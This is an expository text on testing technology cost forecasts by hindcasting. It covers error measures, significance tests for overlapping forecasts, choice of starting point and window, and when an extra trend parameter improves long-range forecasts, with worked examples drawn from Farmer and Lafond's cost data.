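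Data from before a known break in the trend can still improve a forecast. Pesaran and Timmermann showed this for regression forecasts in general in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (2006). The older data bias the estimate but make it less erratic, and the best window balances the two effects. Forecasters rarely know when the trend changed or by how much, so this balance is hard to find in practice. Farmer and Lafond's data contain several clear breaks, yet longer windows still did better on average.

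### Starting from the fitted line or from the latest cost

A least-squares line rarely passes through the last data point. The forecaster can extend the line anyway, as Nagy and colleagues did, or start from the latest observed cost and apply the estimated rate of decline, as Farmer and Lafond did.

In the invented price series used earlier, the line fitted to years 1 to 10 falls by 9.5% a year and reaches $42.50 in year 10, when the actual price was $45. Continuing the line gives $38.50 for year 11. Starting from $45 and falling at the same rate gives $40.70, much closer to the actual price of $41. By year 15, however, the fitted line is closer to the actual price of $24. It gives $25.80, while the forecast from the year 10 price gives $27.30.

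The two forecasts differ by the same 6% every year. One year ahead, that gap can account for most of the error. Ten years ahead, it is usually small compared with the errors from new shocks and a badly estimated rate of decline, so the starting point matters most at short horizons.

Starting the forecast from the latest cost is better if a shock to the cost is permanent, because the latest cost already includes the shock and later costs will not return to the old trend line. If the shock is temporary, starting from the latest cost builds it into the forecast for every later year.

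For technology costs, the evidence mostly favours starting forecasts from the latest cost. Farmer and Lafond found that treating shocks as permanent improved forecasts most at short horizons, where the 2013 forecasts were less accurate than theirs. The 2013 error model also has a large intercept for every law, equivalent to an error of about 7% at a horizon of zero. A forecast that starts from the latest cost has no error at that point, so starting from the fitted line probably explains part of the intercept. That choice might also have affected the ranking of the laws, since Goddard's law did worse because of its high intercept. Repeating the comparison from the latest cost would show whether it still does worse.

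Nagy and colleagues considered that option but kept the fitted line because it matched how earlier authors had presented these laws and gave more stable errors. Their solar forecast looks odd as a result, dropping sharply in the first year because solar costs had recently risen well above the trend. Industry experts expected the rise to be short-lived. Farmer and Lafond, whose data ran to 2013, report that solar module costs deviated far from the trend line in the early 2000s, so the line may well have been the better starting point in this case.

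In *Comparing strategies for matching mortality forecasts to the most recently observed data*, Stoeldraijer, van Duin and colleagues (2018) tested different starting points for forecasts of remaining life expectancy at age 65 in eight Western European countries. They fitted the same standard mortality model to data from 1960 up to successive years from 2005 onwards, and started the forecasts from the model's fitted values, from the last observed death rates, or from an average of the last two to five years. One year ahead, the average error was 0.28 years of life from the fitted values and 0.12 from the last observation. Five years ahead, the errors were 0.38 and 0.22. The gap stayed at 0.16 years, so it made up a smaller share of the error in the longer forecasts.

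Starting from the fitted values did best in two cases, Belgium one year ahead and Spain five years ahead. Belgium was also the country where the model had fitted the latest decade with almost no bias. Stoeldraijer and colleagues therefore recommend starting from the fitted values when the model fits recent years well, and from the last observation when it has underestimated recent progress.

They wanted forecasts to be steady as well as accurate, because some countries tie the retirement age to them and do not want it to jump every year. They measured how much the forecast for 2020 moved each time they added a year of data. Starting from a five-year average gave the steadiest forecasts, with changes that varied by about 0.08 years, compared with 0.16 when starting from the last observation and 0.22 when starting from the fitted values. As a compromise, they suggest using the starting point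 that is most accurate one year ahead, then shifting gradually over about five years to the steadiest one.

### Inputs the forecaster would not have had

The 2013 and 2017 hindcasts of Wright's law used actual production figures, so they tested a conditional forecast, which states what the cost will be if production reaches a certain level. An unconditional forecast states the cost in a certain year without assuming a level of production. Lafond and colleagues trace the practice of supplying the true inputs to a 1983 study by the economists Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff.

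The difference can be large. Suppose that Wright's law holds exactly with an exponent of −0.38, the value for solar panels, and that a forecaster expects cumulative production to quadruple in ten years but it only doubles. The cost will be 30% higher than the forecast. A conditional hindcast would show no error, because it uses actual production. That is appropriate for testing whether cost follows production, but not for testing how well the forecaster would have predicted the cost in that year.

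Testing the unconditional forecast requires predicting production at each origin from the data available by then. The simplest way is to assume production will keep growing at its past average rate, but by Sahal's identity this makes Wright's law almost the same as Moore's. A better production forecast would separate the two laws, but any errors in it would carry over into the cost forecast. Farmer and Lafond suspect that production strays from an exponential trend more systematically than cost does, so these errors could be large.

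The right version depends on the purpose. A government deciding how many solar panels to subsidise chooses or at least influences the level of production, so it wants the conditional forecast. An investor who wants to know the price of panels in 2035 has no control over how many the world makes, and so needs the unconditional one.

### What a published hindcast should state

A reader needs the following details to judge a hindcast or repeat it:

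- Which series the researchers used and how they chose them. Tashman advises describing the group precisely, since results from a vaguely defined mixture are hard to apply to anything else.
- The first and last origins, the spacing between them, and whether the researchers re-estimated the parameters at each one.
- Whether the window is fixed or expanding, its shortest length, and whether other lengths change the result. If the researchers chose the length because it gave the smallest errors, they should say so, because that choice used information from after the origins.
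- Whether the forecasts start from the fitted line, the latest observation or an average of recent years.
- Where the future values of any inputs came from.
- The number of forecasts and the number of series at each horizon, and the share that comes from the longest series. "8,212 forecasts" gives a quite different impression from "8,212 forecasts, a third of them about milk".
- Whether every law faced exactly the same forecasts. A law that cannot produce a forecast in some difficult cases will look better if the researchers leave those cases out for that law alone. The evaluation code in *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* checks that all methods cover the same houses, origins and horizons before it computes any score.
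- How the researchers measured the errors, and how they allowed for the overlap between forecasts when they tested whether one law beat another.

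## Scoring the errors and ranking the laws

A hindcast on a few dozen technologies can produce thousands of errors for each law. Ranking the laws from these errors takes several decisions, and a different decision can change which law comes first. *Evaluating Forecasting Methods* (Armstrong, 2001) therefore lists fixing the criteria before seeing any results as a standard principle.

### Which mistakes each measure punishes

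Suppose a component turns out to cost $24. One forecaster predicted $48 and another $12, so both were wrong by a factor of two. The usual measures score these mistakes differently.

| Measure | Forecast of $48 | Forecast of $12 |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | $24 | $12 |
| Squared error | 576 | 144 |
| Percentage error (share of the actual cost) | 100% | 50% |
| Log error | −0.69 | 0.69 |

Absolute error is measured in dollars, so in a comparison of many products the expensive ones get nearly all the weight. Squaring the errors makes this worse, and it also makes one error of $10 count as much as a hundred errors of $1. The M-competition, for example, compared forecasting methods on 1,001 economic and business series. Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods*, report that when the statistician Chris Chatfield re-examined the results, he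 found that five of the series had largely determined the ranking by squared error.

Percentage error removes the units but penalizes high forecasts more than low ones. A cost forecast cannot go below zero, so a low forecast can miss by at most 100%, while a high one can miss by any amount. This rewards forecasters for aiming low. If a cost is equally likely to be $50 or $100, the expected percentage error is 25% for a forecast of $50 and 37.5% for a forecast of $75. According to *Percentage and Relative Error Measures in Forecast Evaluation*, the problem extends to two large families of measures, which can reward forecasts that are too low or too high.

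Log error treats the $48 and the $12 as equal mistakes, which suits laws about proportional change. But it also counts a $1 miss on a $1 item as much as a $100 miss on a $100 item, which is a drawback for anyone with a budget. A forecast made in logs also aims at the median cost, which the actual cost is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. Farmer and Lafond chose the median partly because, unlike the mean, it can be forecast without estimating the volatility. The mean and median can differ a lot. If the log errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.69, the mean cost is 27% above the median, and a planner who needs the mean should add 27% to the forecast.

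### Putting memory chips and aluminium on one scale

Log error doesn't account for some technologies being much harder to forecast than others. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the volatility is 0.38 for DRAM, a type of memory chip, and 0.08 for primary aluminium. A log error of 0.4 one year ahead is therefore ordinary for DRAM but very unusual for aluminium. In an average of squared errors, a typical DRAM error would count about 23 times as much as a typical aluminium error. The 2015 and 2017 studies corrected for this by dividing each error by volatility, which turns the 0.4 into about 1 for DRAM and 5 for aluminium.

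Comparing two laws requires dividing their errors by the same number. Wright's and Moore's laws produce separate estimates of how noisy a technology is, and dividing each law's errors by its own estimate would favour the law that fit the past less closely. Lafond and colleagues therefore used the volatility estimated from Moore's law for both.

The other common benchmark is the error of a naive forecast, which assumes that the cost will stay at its latest value. Armstrong and Collopy divide each error by the naive forecast's error for the same year. If a method forecasts 120, the naive forecast is 105 and the actual value is 115, the ratio is 5/10, or 0.5. The ratio becomes very large when the naive forecast is nearly right, so they cap it at 10 and also set a floor of 0.01.

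Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, found that many standard measures gave infinite or undefined values on ordinary data, such as the monthly sales of a lubricant that sold nothing in some months. They proposed dividing the errors for each series by the average size of the naive forecast's one-step errors within the training window, which is zero only if the series never changed in that window. In the invented price series used earlier, the price moved by an average of $6.11 a year over the first ten years, so the fitted line's error of $1.80 in year 15 scores about 0.3.

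For costs with a strong trend, it seems better to divide forecast errors by volatility than by the typical error of a naive forecast. The log cost of geothermal electricity fell by 0.049 a year on average with a volatility of only 0.022, so a naive forecast would typically have missed by about 0.05, mainly because it ignored the trend. Dividing by 0.05 would make every law look good here, since any of them can follow a steady decline. The choice of divisor changes how much each technology counts in the average, but not which law does better on a given technology, because the laws' errors are all divided by the same number.

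Armstrong and Collopy also tested how repeatable the rankings were under six measures. They split 90 annual series into five groups of 18, ranked eleven forecasting methods within each group, and checked how well the rankings agreed between groups. For forecasts one year ahead, the average rank correlation was 0.26 when they ranked methods by root-mean-square error in the original units, and 0.82 when they ranked them by the share of series on which each method beat the naive forecast. They calculated that it would take 170 series to make the rankings by root-mean-square error as repeatable as the rankings by share were with 18.

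A repeatable measure can still be a poor one. A win count, for example, ignores the size of the errors, and in the full samples it agreed less well with the consensus of all six measures than most of the others did. The result for root-mean-square error comes from unscaled data, so it should apply much less to squared log errors divided by volatility. The average correlation between the measures' rankings rose from 0.34 on one set of 18 series to 0.68 on all 90. A database of about fifty technologies falls between these sizes, so it is worth checking whether the same law wins under two or three measures.

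### Long records in a pooled average

Even after scaling, the longest records can still dominate because they yield more forecasts. With training windows of five yearly changes, a 40-year record yields 595 forecasts and a 15-year record yields 45. The table shows how this can change a ranking. Its scores are invented averages of squared, scaled errors, and lower is better.

| Technology | Length of record | Forecasts | Law A | Law B |
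|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 years | 595 | 4 | 5 |
| Second | 15 years | 45 | 6 | 4 |
| Third | 15 years | 45 | 6 | 4 |
| Average over all forecasts | | 685 | **4.3** | 4.9 |
| Average over technologies | | | 5.3 | **4.3** |

Law A ranks first on the pooled average because it did better on the technology that supplied 87% of the forecasts. Law B did better on the other two and ranks first if each technology counts equally.

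Weighting technologies equally estimates how well a law would do on another technology, which is what most people want to know. But the average error from a short record then counts as much as the average from a long one. The short record's average is unreliable because it rests on a few dozen overlapping forecasts. Researchers can compromise by capping the horizon or leaving out very long records. The 2013 contest instead used a statistical model of the errors with a separate adjustment for each technology.

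Farmer and Lafond also checked whether their results depended on a few technologies. They removed about half of the technologies at random, recalculated the errors, and repeated this 10,000 times. The way errors grew with the horizon hardly changed. This check would not reveal a bias shared by the whole database, such as a bias toward products that succeeded.

### Ranking at each horizon

A single average can also hide that different laws are better at different horizons. Suppose a researcher hindcasts two laws on ten technologies, each with a 12-year record, using windows of five yearly changes. The table gives the average absolute log error, again with invented numbers.

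| Forecast horizon (years) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of forecasts | 60 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Law A | **0.05** | **0.10** | **0.16** | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Law B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.20 | **0.23** | **0.27** | **0.32** |

Law A is better up to three years ahead and law B from four years on. Averaging the six columns gives 0.217 for both laws. Averaging over all 210 forecasts gives 0.154 for A and 0.184 for B, but A comes out ahead only because short forecasts greatly outnumber long ones. Someone planning six years ahead would do better with B, which typically misses by a factor of 1.38, compared with 1.52 for A.

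One would expect this pattern if A starts from the latest cost but estimates the trend badly, while B estimates the trend well but has a poor starting point. A milder version appeared in the 2013 contest, where Goddard's law was weak at short horizons and the SKC law was weak at long ones. A ranking should therefore give the error at each horizon, or at least at the horizons people care about.

Errors at different horizons usually come from different sets of technologies, because technologies with short records drop out as the horizon grows. If those with long records happen to be easy to forecast, the error may appear to grow more slowly than it does. To measure how one law's error grows, a researcher can include only technologies that have forecasts at every horizon.

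### Testing whether the difference is luck

Law B could have a lower error than law A on ten-year forecasts by chance, so ranking them requires estimating how often two equally good laws would show a gap that large. Counting every forecast as independent evidence would make the gap look far more convincing than it is.

Neighbouring forecasts overlap, so their errors are not independent. The error of a forecast *h* years ahead includes some of the same future shocks as the errors of the *h* − 1 forecasts made just before it and the *h* − 1 made just after it. The closest of these also share most of its training window.

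Frank Diebold and Roberto Mariano devised the standard test for this situation in 1995. It compares two laws at one horizon, *h*, using *n* forecasts made from successive origins:

1. For each forecast, take law A's squared log error minus law B's. Call this difference *d*. A positive *d* means that B was closer.
2. Average the differences to get *d̄*.
3. Estimate how variable the differences are, allowing for the overlap:
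 *ω*² = *γ*<sub>0</sub> + 2(*γ*<sub>1</sub> + … + *γ*<sub>*h*−1</sub>).
 Here *γ*<sub>0</sub> is the variance of the differences and *γ*<sub>*j*</sub> is the covariance between differences whose origins are *j* years apart.
4. Calculate DM = √*n* × *d̄*/*ω*. If the laws are equally accurate and *n* is large, DM follows a standard bell curve, so a value beyond 1.96 in either direction would occur about 5% of the time.

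Using differences helps because both laws miss the same shocks, and much of that common error cancels.

Suppose ten forecasts two years ahead give differences of 3, 5, 1, −2, 0, 4, 6, 2, −1 and 2 hundredths. Their average is 2, *γ*<sub>0</sub> is 6.0 and *γ*<sub>1</sub> is 1.6. Ignoring the overlap gives √10 × 2/√6.0 = 2.58, which looks strongly significant. Allowing for the overlap gives *ω*² = 6.0 + 3.2 = 9.2 and DM = 2.09, which is still just significant.

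With only ten forecasts, however, the estimate of *ω* is itself unreliable and tends to be too small. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997), in *Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors*, proposed multiplying DM by

√[(*n* + 1 − 2*h* + *h*(*h* − 1)/*n*)/*n*]

and comparing the result with Student's *t* distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom, which has wider tails than the bell curve. For *n* = 10 and *h* = 2 the factor is 0.85, which reduces the statistic to 1.77. The threshold rises to 2.26, so the evidence that B is better is no longer significant.

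The correction becomes severe on short records. A 20-year record with five-change windows gives 14 forecasts one year ahead, and the original DM statistic has to exceed 2.24 to be significant at the 5% level. The same record gives ten forecasts five years ahead, and the statistic has to exceed 4.13. It gives only five forecasts ten years ahead, and the test cannot be done, because whenever there are no more forecasts than years in the horizon, the formula for *ω*² adds up every covariance in the sample, and that sum is always zero.

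The estimate of *ω*² can even be negative. *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples* (Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse, 2017) reports simulations of forecasts six steps ahead, in which the estimate was negative about 20% of the time with 16 forecasts and over 40% of the time with eight. Diebold and Mariano had suggested treating a negative estimate as zero, which automatically counts the laws as different in accuracy. In the worst cases, the test then found a difference between equally accurate forecasts almost half the time, though it was designed to do so 10% of the time.

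For forecasts more than one step ahead, Harvey and colleagues recommend Laura Coroneo and Fabrizio Iacone's version of the test. It uses a variance estimate that cannot be negative and sets much stricter thresholds. In nearly all their simulations, it wrongly rejected equal accuracy less than 12% of the time. For forecasts one step ahead, they still prefer the 1997 version, which is better at detecting real differences.

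The test requires an error measure whose average settles down as the sample grows. Franses (2015), in *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error*, argues that squared, absolute and scaled errors meet this condition, while percentage errors and errors relative to a naive forecast do not. Franses ran 10,000 simulations, each with 1,000 forecasts from each of two models. The test statistic followed the bell curve for the first group of measures and was far from it for the second. Squared log errors should be safe, since they are squared errors on a logged series.

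The Diebold-Mariano test was designed for one series. With many technologies, a simple alternative is to average each law's errors within each technology and count how often each law has the lower average. If two laws were equally good and the technologies were independent, one law would have the lower average in 33 or more of 51 technologies about 5% of the time. But the technologies aren't fully independent. Many of those in the cost database are chemicals from the same decades, and a jump in the price of oil would affect most of them at once, so the threshold should be higher than 33.

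Nested laws need a further adjustment. Clark and West (2004) show in *Using Out-of-Sample Mean Squared Prediction Errors to Test the Martingale Difference Hypothesis* that when the extra terms are useless, the two laws are equally good in principle, but the larger one is expected to have the higher error in the sample. The best of a dozen laws will probably look good by chance, so a researcher who has tried that many also has to allow for this.

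### The simulated-data test

Farmer and Lafond avoided formulas for correlated errors by simulating the whole hindcast. They assumed that the law was true, created artificial cost records from it, and looked at what errors the hindcast would produce:

1. For each technology, estimate the drift and volatility from the full record.
2. Generate an artificial record of the same length. Each year's log cost is the previous year's plus the drift plus a random shock, part of which may carry over into the next year.
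3. Hindcast the artificial records exactly as the real ones, with the same windows, origins, horizons and scaling, and calculate the average squared error at each horizon.
4. Repeat with new random shocks thousands of times. The results show how much the average error varies by luck when the law is true.
5. See where the error from the real data falls. If it lies outside the range that contains 95% of the simulated values, the law in that form is hard to reconcile with the data.

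The overlap between forecasts needs no correction because the artificial forecasts overlap in the same way. They also include the effects of unequal record lengths and badly estimated volatilities.

The simplest version of Moore's law, with independent yearly shocks, failed this test. Its simulated squared errors were about half the size of the real ones, which fell well outside the simulated 95% range. Farmer and Lafond then let 63% of each shock carry over into the next year, which gives neighbouring yearly changes a correlation of about 0.45. The simulated errors now matched the real ones at horizons from one to twenty years, though the real errors were at the edge of the range one year ahead and comfortably inside it only from three years on.

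They had chosen 63% because it gave the best match, so the agreement is partly built in. They point out that a single number could easily have failed to fit twenty horizons at once. They also compared the whole distribution of errors with its predicted shape. If the law with 63% carry-over were true, a mismatch as large as the real one would occur in 16% to 21% of simulations, depending on how they measured the mismatch.

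But the carry-over estimated from each technology's own record averaged only about 25%, and with that value the distribution of errors failed the same comparison. Something else may be making the real errors larger, perhaps changes in trend that the law leaves out. Farmer and Lafond say they cannot tell whether the model is correctly specified.

Lafond and colleagues ran the same kind of test on Wright's law with 19% carry-over, and the law passed. They also simulated forecasts to check how much overlap matters. They generated 198,000 forecasts from 200 artificial 50-year records, and another 198,000 from separate seven-year records, one forecast per record. The separate forecasts followed the theoretical distribution, but the overlapping ones departed from it slightly, even though the law was exactly true in the simulation and the forecasts used the true volatility.

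Passing such a test means the errors are about as large as expected if the law is true. It does not rule out rival laws, and both Moore's and Wright's laws passed in some form. Lafond and colleagues say they did not test whether the errors could also arise if the link between production and cost were spurious.

A researcher could adapt the method to compare laws by generating artificial records from Moore's law, hindcasting them with both laws, and counting how often Wright's law beats Moore's law by as much as it did on the real records. Repeating this with records generated from Wright's law would show whether the database is good enough to distinguish the two laws. It probably isn't, because production grew so smoothly in most of these technologies.

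### One series with one or two long forecasts

Many practical questions concern a single series. With five-change windows, a 31-year record allows only two ten-year forecasts that share no yearly changes, but this is enough to discredit a law that fails badly. If the log cost has a volatility of 0.10 with independent shocks, Moore's law fitted to five changes should have a typical ten-year error of 0.55 in log cost, or a factor of 1.7. If the actual cost is five times the forecast, something is wrong with the law or the volatility estimate, because an error that large should happen less than 1% of the time. An error of a factor of two would not be unusual.

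Two forecasts are rarely enough to rank two laws. If the laws are equally good, one of them will win both forecasts half the time. For wins alone to be significant at the 5% level, the same law would have to win six out of six independent forecasts, which happens by chance one time in 32. Six ten-year forecasts that share no yearly changes would need a 91-year record, and even the milk series covers only 79 years.

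The size of the errors can be more informative than the number of wins if each law comes with a range of uncertainty. An outcome well inside one law's range and far outside the other's is evidence against the second law, even from a single forecast. This works only when the laws make very different forecasts, as they may if one predicts a steady decline and the other a levelling off.

Because long records were scarce, Farmer and Lafond assumed that all technologies follow the same random process and differ only in drift and volatility. This assumption, which they call bold, let them judge a forecast of solar module prices up to 2030 by the record of dozens of other products. Someone who has no comparable series to draw on will often have to report that several laws remain possible.

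## Why an extra parameter costs more the further ahead one forecasts

In the invented price series, the cubic was about 15% too high one year ahead and nearly five times too high after five years. Noise in the training window causes some error in every parameter, and the effect of that error on the forecast grows as the curve extends beyond the window. For simple laws, a forecaster can calculate how much it grows and therefore when an extra parameter is worth having.

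### Where forecast errors come from

A forecast misses partly because of future shocks that nobody could have predicted. The law may also have the wrong form, and its parameters are estimates from a short and noisy record. *Predictive Non-equilibrium Social Science* (2013) gives the standard way to add these up:

expected squared error = variance of the future noise + (error from wrong form)² + variance from estimation.

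If we could rerun history many times with the same underlying trend but different shocks, and fit the same law each time, the forecasts would scatter around their average. This scatter is the estimation error. The gap between the average forecast and the true trend is the bias, which comes from the law's wrong form.

Adding a parameter cannot reduce the future noise. It may reduce the bias, but it nearly always increases the estimation error, so it improves the forecast only if the bias falls by more than the estimation error rises.

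### The error of a random walk with drift

In Farmer and Lafond's version of Moore's law, a random walk with drift, the log cost changes each year by the drift *μ* plus an independent random shock whose standard deviation is the volatility, *K*. The expected error of a forecast *h* years ahead follows in a few steps:

1. After *h* years, the log cost will be its latest value plus *hμ* plus the sum of *h* shocks.
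2. The forecaster does not know *μ* and estimates it as the average of the last *m* yearly changes. The forecast is the latest value plus *h* times this estimate.
3. The latest value cancels, so the error is *h* times the mistake in the drift, plus the sum of the *h* future shocks.
4. The sum of *h* independent shocks has variance *hK*². An average of *m* changes has variance *K*²/*m*, and multiplying the mistake by *h* multiplies its variance by *h*².
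5. The past shocks that spoiled the estimate are independent of the future ones, so the two variances add:

expected squared error = *K*²(*h* + *h*²/*m*).

The derivation assumes that the law is true, so there is no bias term. With five yearly changes in the training window, the bracket grows as follows.

| Forecast horizon (years) | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future shocks, *h* | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
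| Estimated drift, *h*²/5 | 0.2 | 5 | 20 | 80 |
| Total | 1.2 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
| Typical log error if *K* = 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 1.00 |

Error in the estimated drift causes a sixth of the expected squared error one year ahead and four-fifths of it twenty years ahead. Its share is half when the horizon is as long as the training window. With a training window of 33 changes, the number Farmer and Lafond had for solar modules, the expected squared error at twenty years would be 32 instead of 100.

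The *h*² term appears whether or not shocks are permanent. Sampson (1991), in *The Effect of Parameter Uncertainty on Forecast Variances and Confidence Intervals*, compared the random walk with a law in which costs scatter around a fixed trend line. If the forecaster knows the parameters exactly, the variance of the forecast error grows in proportion to the horizon for the random walk and stays bounded for the trend line. If the forecaster has to estimate them, both variances grow with the square of the horizon.

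The forecaster also has to estimate the volatility. Farmer and Lafond show that an error divided by the estimated volatility and by √(*h* + *h*²/*m*) follows Student's *t* distribution with *m* − 1 degrees of freedom. The variance of that distribution is (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3), so the average squared error in units of estimated volatility is

(*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (*h* + *h*²/*m*).

With five changes, the extra factor is 2. The *t* distribution also has wide tails. If five changes give an estimated volatility of 0.10, a 95% range for the cost ten years ahead extends a factor of 4.6 above and below the forecast. A normal distribution would give a factor of 2.9, making the range too narrow.

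They could match their data only if part of each shock carried over into the next year. According to a formula in Lafond and colleagues, carrying over a share *θ* multiplies the expected squared error at long horizons by about (1 + *θ*)²/(1 + *θ*²), which is 1.9 for the best-matching share, 63%. Solar modules had a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15, so the expected fall in log cost over the 17 years from 2013 to 2030 is 1.7. The typical error, including the carry-over, is about 1.03. A cost as high in 2030 as in 2013 would therefore be a miss of 1.65 typical errors, which has a probability of about 5%, the figure they published. Without carry-over, the typical error would be 0.76 and the probability just over 1%.

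The errors in their hindcasts did grow roughly in proportion to *h* + *h*²/*m*. At the longest horizons, actual costs tended to be somewhat higher than forecast, which would be a sign of bias. But up to eleven years ahead, this tendency was too weak to distinguish from chance, and few technologies had records long enough to test it further out.

### A straight line against a parabola

The same calculation shows how much error a useless parameter adds. Suppose the log cost follows a straight line, with independent deviations of standard deviation σ = 0.1, or about 10%. One forecaster fits a line to ten years of data, and another fits a parabola.

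It helps to measure time from the middle of the training window. Call this *x*, so that the ten years run from −4.5 to 4.5 and a forecast *h* years ahead is at *x* = 4.5 + *h*. The expected squared error of the line is

σ²(1 + 1/10 + *x*²/82.5).

The 1 comes from the deviation in the year being forecast, the 1/10 from estimating the height of the line, and *x*²/82.5 from estimating its slope. The 82.5 is the sum of *x*² over the ten years.

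The parabola has all of these errors and one more,

σ²(*x*² − 8.25)²/528.

The average of *x*² over the window is 8.25, and *x*² − 8.25 is the part of the parabola that no straight line can fit. The forecaster can estimate the curvature only from this part, whose squares sum to 528 over the ten years.

One year ahead, the typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) is 0.121 for the line and only slightly larger, 0.154, for the parabola. Five years ahead, it is 0.148 for the line and 0.386 for the parabola. Ten years ahead, it is 0.191 and 0.900, which means the line typically misses by a factor of 1.2 and the parabola by a factor of 2.5. The parabola's forecasts are right on average, because a straight line is a parabola with zero curvature, but any single forecast is likely to be far off.

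The forecast error caused by a wrong slope grows in proportion to the distance from the middle of the window. The error from a wrong curvature grows with the square of that distance, and the error from a wrong cubic term grows with its cube. A cubic fitted to the same ten points would have a typical error of 0.22 one year ahead and 5.2 ten years ahead. In the *Nonlinear regression* section of their textbook, Hyndman and Athanasopoulos recommend against forecasting with quadratic or higher-order trends, because the extrapolations are often very unrealistic.

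### The break-even rule

Of course, the true path may be curved. Suppose its curvature is *c*, the coefficient of *x*². The line cannot follow the curve, so it gains a bias of *c*(*x*² − 8.25). Subtracting the parabola's expected squared error from the line's leaves

(*x*² − 8.25)² × (*c*² − σ²/528).

The horizon appears only in the first factor, which is a square and so cannot be negative. The second factor therefore decides which curve is better. The parabola is better if the true curvature exceeds σ/√528, or about 0.0044; otherwise the line is better. This threshold is the same one year and ten years ahead, but the first factor grows from 484 to 40,804 between those horizons, so the gain or loss is 84 times as large.

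A curvature of 0.0044 is quite visible. A cost falling by 10% a year at the start of the window would be falling by only about 2% a year at the end. The table gives the line's typical errors for different true curvatures. The parabola's errors are the same in every case.

| Forecast horizon (years) | 1 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parabola | 0.154 | 0.386 | 0.900 |
| Line, no true curvature | 0.121 | 0.148 | 0.191 |
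| Line, half the threshold (0.0022) | 0.130 | 0.232 | 0.479 |
| Line, at the threshold (0.0044) | 0.154 | 0.386 | 0.900 |
| Line, twice the threshold (0.0087) | 0.227 | 0.729 | 1.769 |

At half the threshold, the line's typical error ten years ahead is little more than half the parabola's, even though the line has the wrong form. At twice the threshold, the parabola is clearly better, and the gap again widens the further ahead one forecasts. An extra parameter can therefore greatly improve long-range forecasts, as long as the effect it describes is large enough to estimate.

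The threshold is the standard error of the estimated curvature, the typical amount by which noise throws the estimate off. Including a parameter therefore improves the forecast if its true value is larger than its standard error. Shmueli's *To Explain or to Predict?* (2011) derives a similar condition for regressions. Leaving out a real influence improves predictions when the data are noisy, when the influence is weak, when the variables are highly correlated, and when the sample is small or the omitted variable hardly varied. A short cost record usually has several of these problems.

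An extra parameter matters much less for forecasts one step ahead. In *Selecting a Model for Forecasting*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2018) compare two regressions that differ by one variable and find almost the same threshold of one standard error. They calculate that, with 50 observations, a useless variable adds only about 2% to the expected squared error one step ahead. By contrast, the parabola fitted to ten points has an expected squared error 22 times that of the line when forecasting ten years ahead.

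The rule is hard to apply because nobody knows the true curvature. If it is exactly at the threshold, the estimate from ten points will fall between zero and 0.0087 about two-thirds of the time, so a forecaster who sees an estimate of 0.006 can't tell whether the parabola will help or hurt. Castle and colleagues suggest keeping a variable if a significance test rejects a zero effect at the 16% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%. One of the standard penalties for parameters amounts to the same test when two nested laws differ by one parameter.

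### Whether a drift is worth estimating

Even the single parameter of Moore's law may not be worth having. A naive forecast of no change suffers the same future shocks as the random walk with drift. Ignoring the drift gives it a bias of *hμ*, so its expected squared error is *K*²*h* + *μ*²*h*². With an estimated drift the expected squared error is *K*²*h* + *K*²*h*²/*m*. Estimating the drift therefore pays if

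*μ*² > *K*²/*m*,

and the horizon drops out again.

The drifts and volatilities in Farmer and Lafond's table give opposite answers for aluminium and solar modules when the window has five changes.

| | Primary aluminium | Solar modules |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | −0.02 | −0.10 |
| Volatility | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Smallest drift worth estimating from five changes | 0.036 | 0.067 |
| Typical error ten years ahead, naive forecast | 0.32 | 1.11 |
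| Typical error ten years ahead, estimated drift | 0.44 | 0.82 |

Solar modules got cheaper fast enough for three yearly changes to justify estimating the trend. Aluminium needs more than 16, but this figure is sensitive to rounding. With the drift of −0.022 that Lafond and colleagues reported in a later study, 14 changes are enough. Aluminium did get cheaper, but someone with only six years of its costs would have done better to forecast no change.

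Most technologies in the database are more like solar modules. Only three of the 51 in Lafond and colleagues' table, the two aluminium series and primary magnesium, have a drift too small to be worth estimating from five changes. This is partly because the 2017 study drew on a set that Farmer and Lafond had already filtered. They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount.

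Fast-improving technologies also tend to be more volatile. Farmer and Lafond fitted a line in which volatility is 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. For a technology on that line, five changes are enough to make the drift worth estimating if it is above about 0.014 a year. They are not enough for aluminium, which is much more volatile than the line predicts for its slow progress.

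They applied the same reasoning to the carry-over of shocks. In principle every technology has its own value, but estimates from five changes are so erratic that using a single value for all technologies gives better forecasts, even though it is wrong for most of them. They call this "a classic bias-variance trade-off". Even with a single value, adding the carry-over to the forecasts reduced the error by only a few percent one year ahead and by less further ahead. They therefore used it to work out how uncertain their forecasts were and left it out of the forecasts themselves.

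### What the rule assumes, and when rankings cross

Real rankings do change with the horizon, as they did in the 2013 contest. The break-even rule does not allow this, because it rests on assumptions that real comparisons often break:

- The laws are nested and differ by exactly one parameter.
- The larger law has the right form, and its parameters stay the same after the origin.
- Deviations from the law are independent and equally large. If they last for several years, the extra parameter is harder to estimate and the threshold is higher.
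- The forecaster knows the future values of any inputs, such as production.
- The score is the average squared error over many repetitions. In any single case the worse law can win by luck.

When two laws differ by two parameters, which one forecasts better can depend on the horizon. In the ten-point example, suppose the true path is a parabola with three times the threshold curvature, about 0.013. One year ahead, a cubic has a typical error of 0.22 and a straight line 0.31, because the cubic can follow the bend. Five years ahead the errors are 1.35 and 1.08, and ten years ahead they are 5.2 and 2.6. The cubic's quadratic term helps at every horizon, but the harm from its unneeded cubic term grows faster and eventually outweighs the help. A fitted parabola has a smaller error than either at every horizon.

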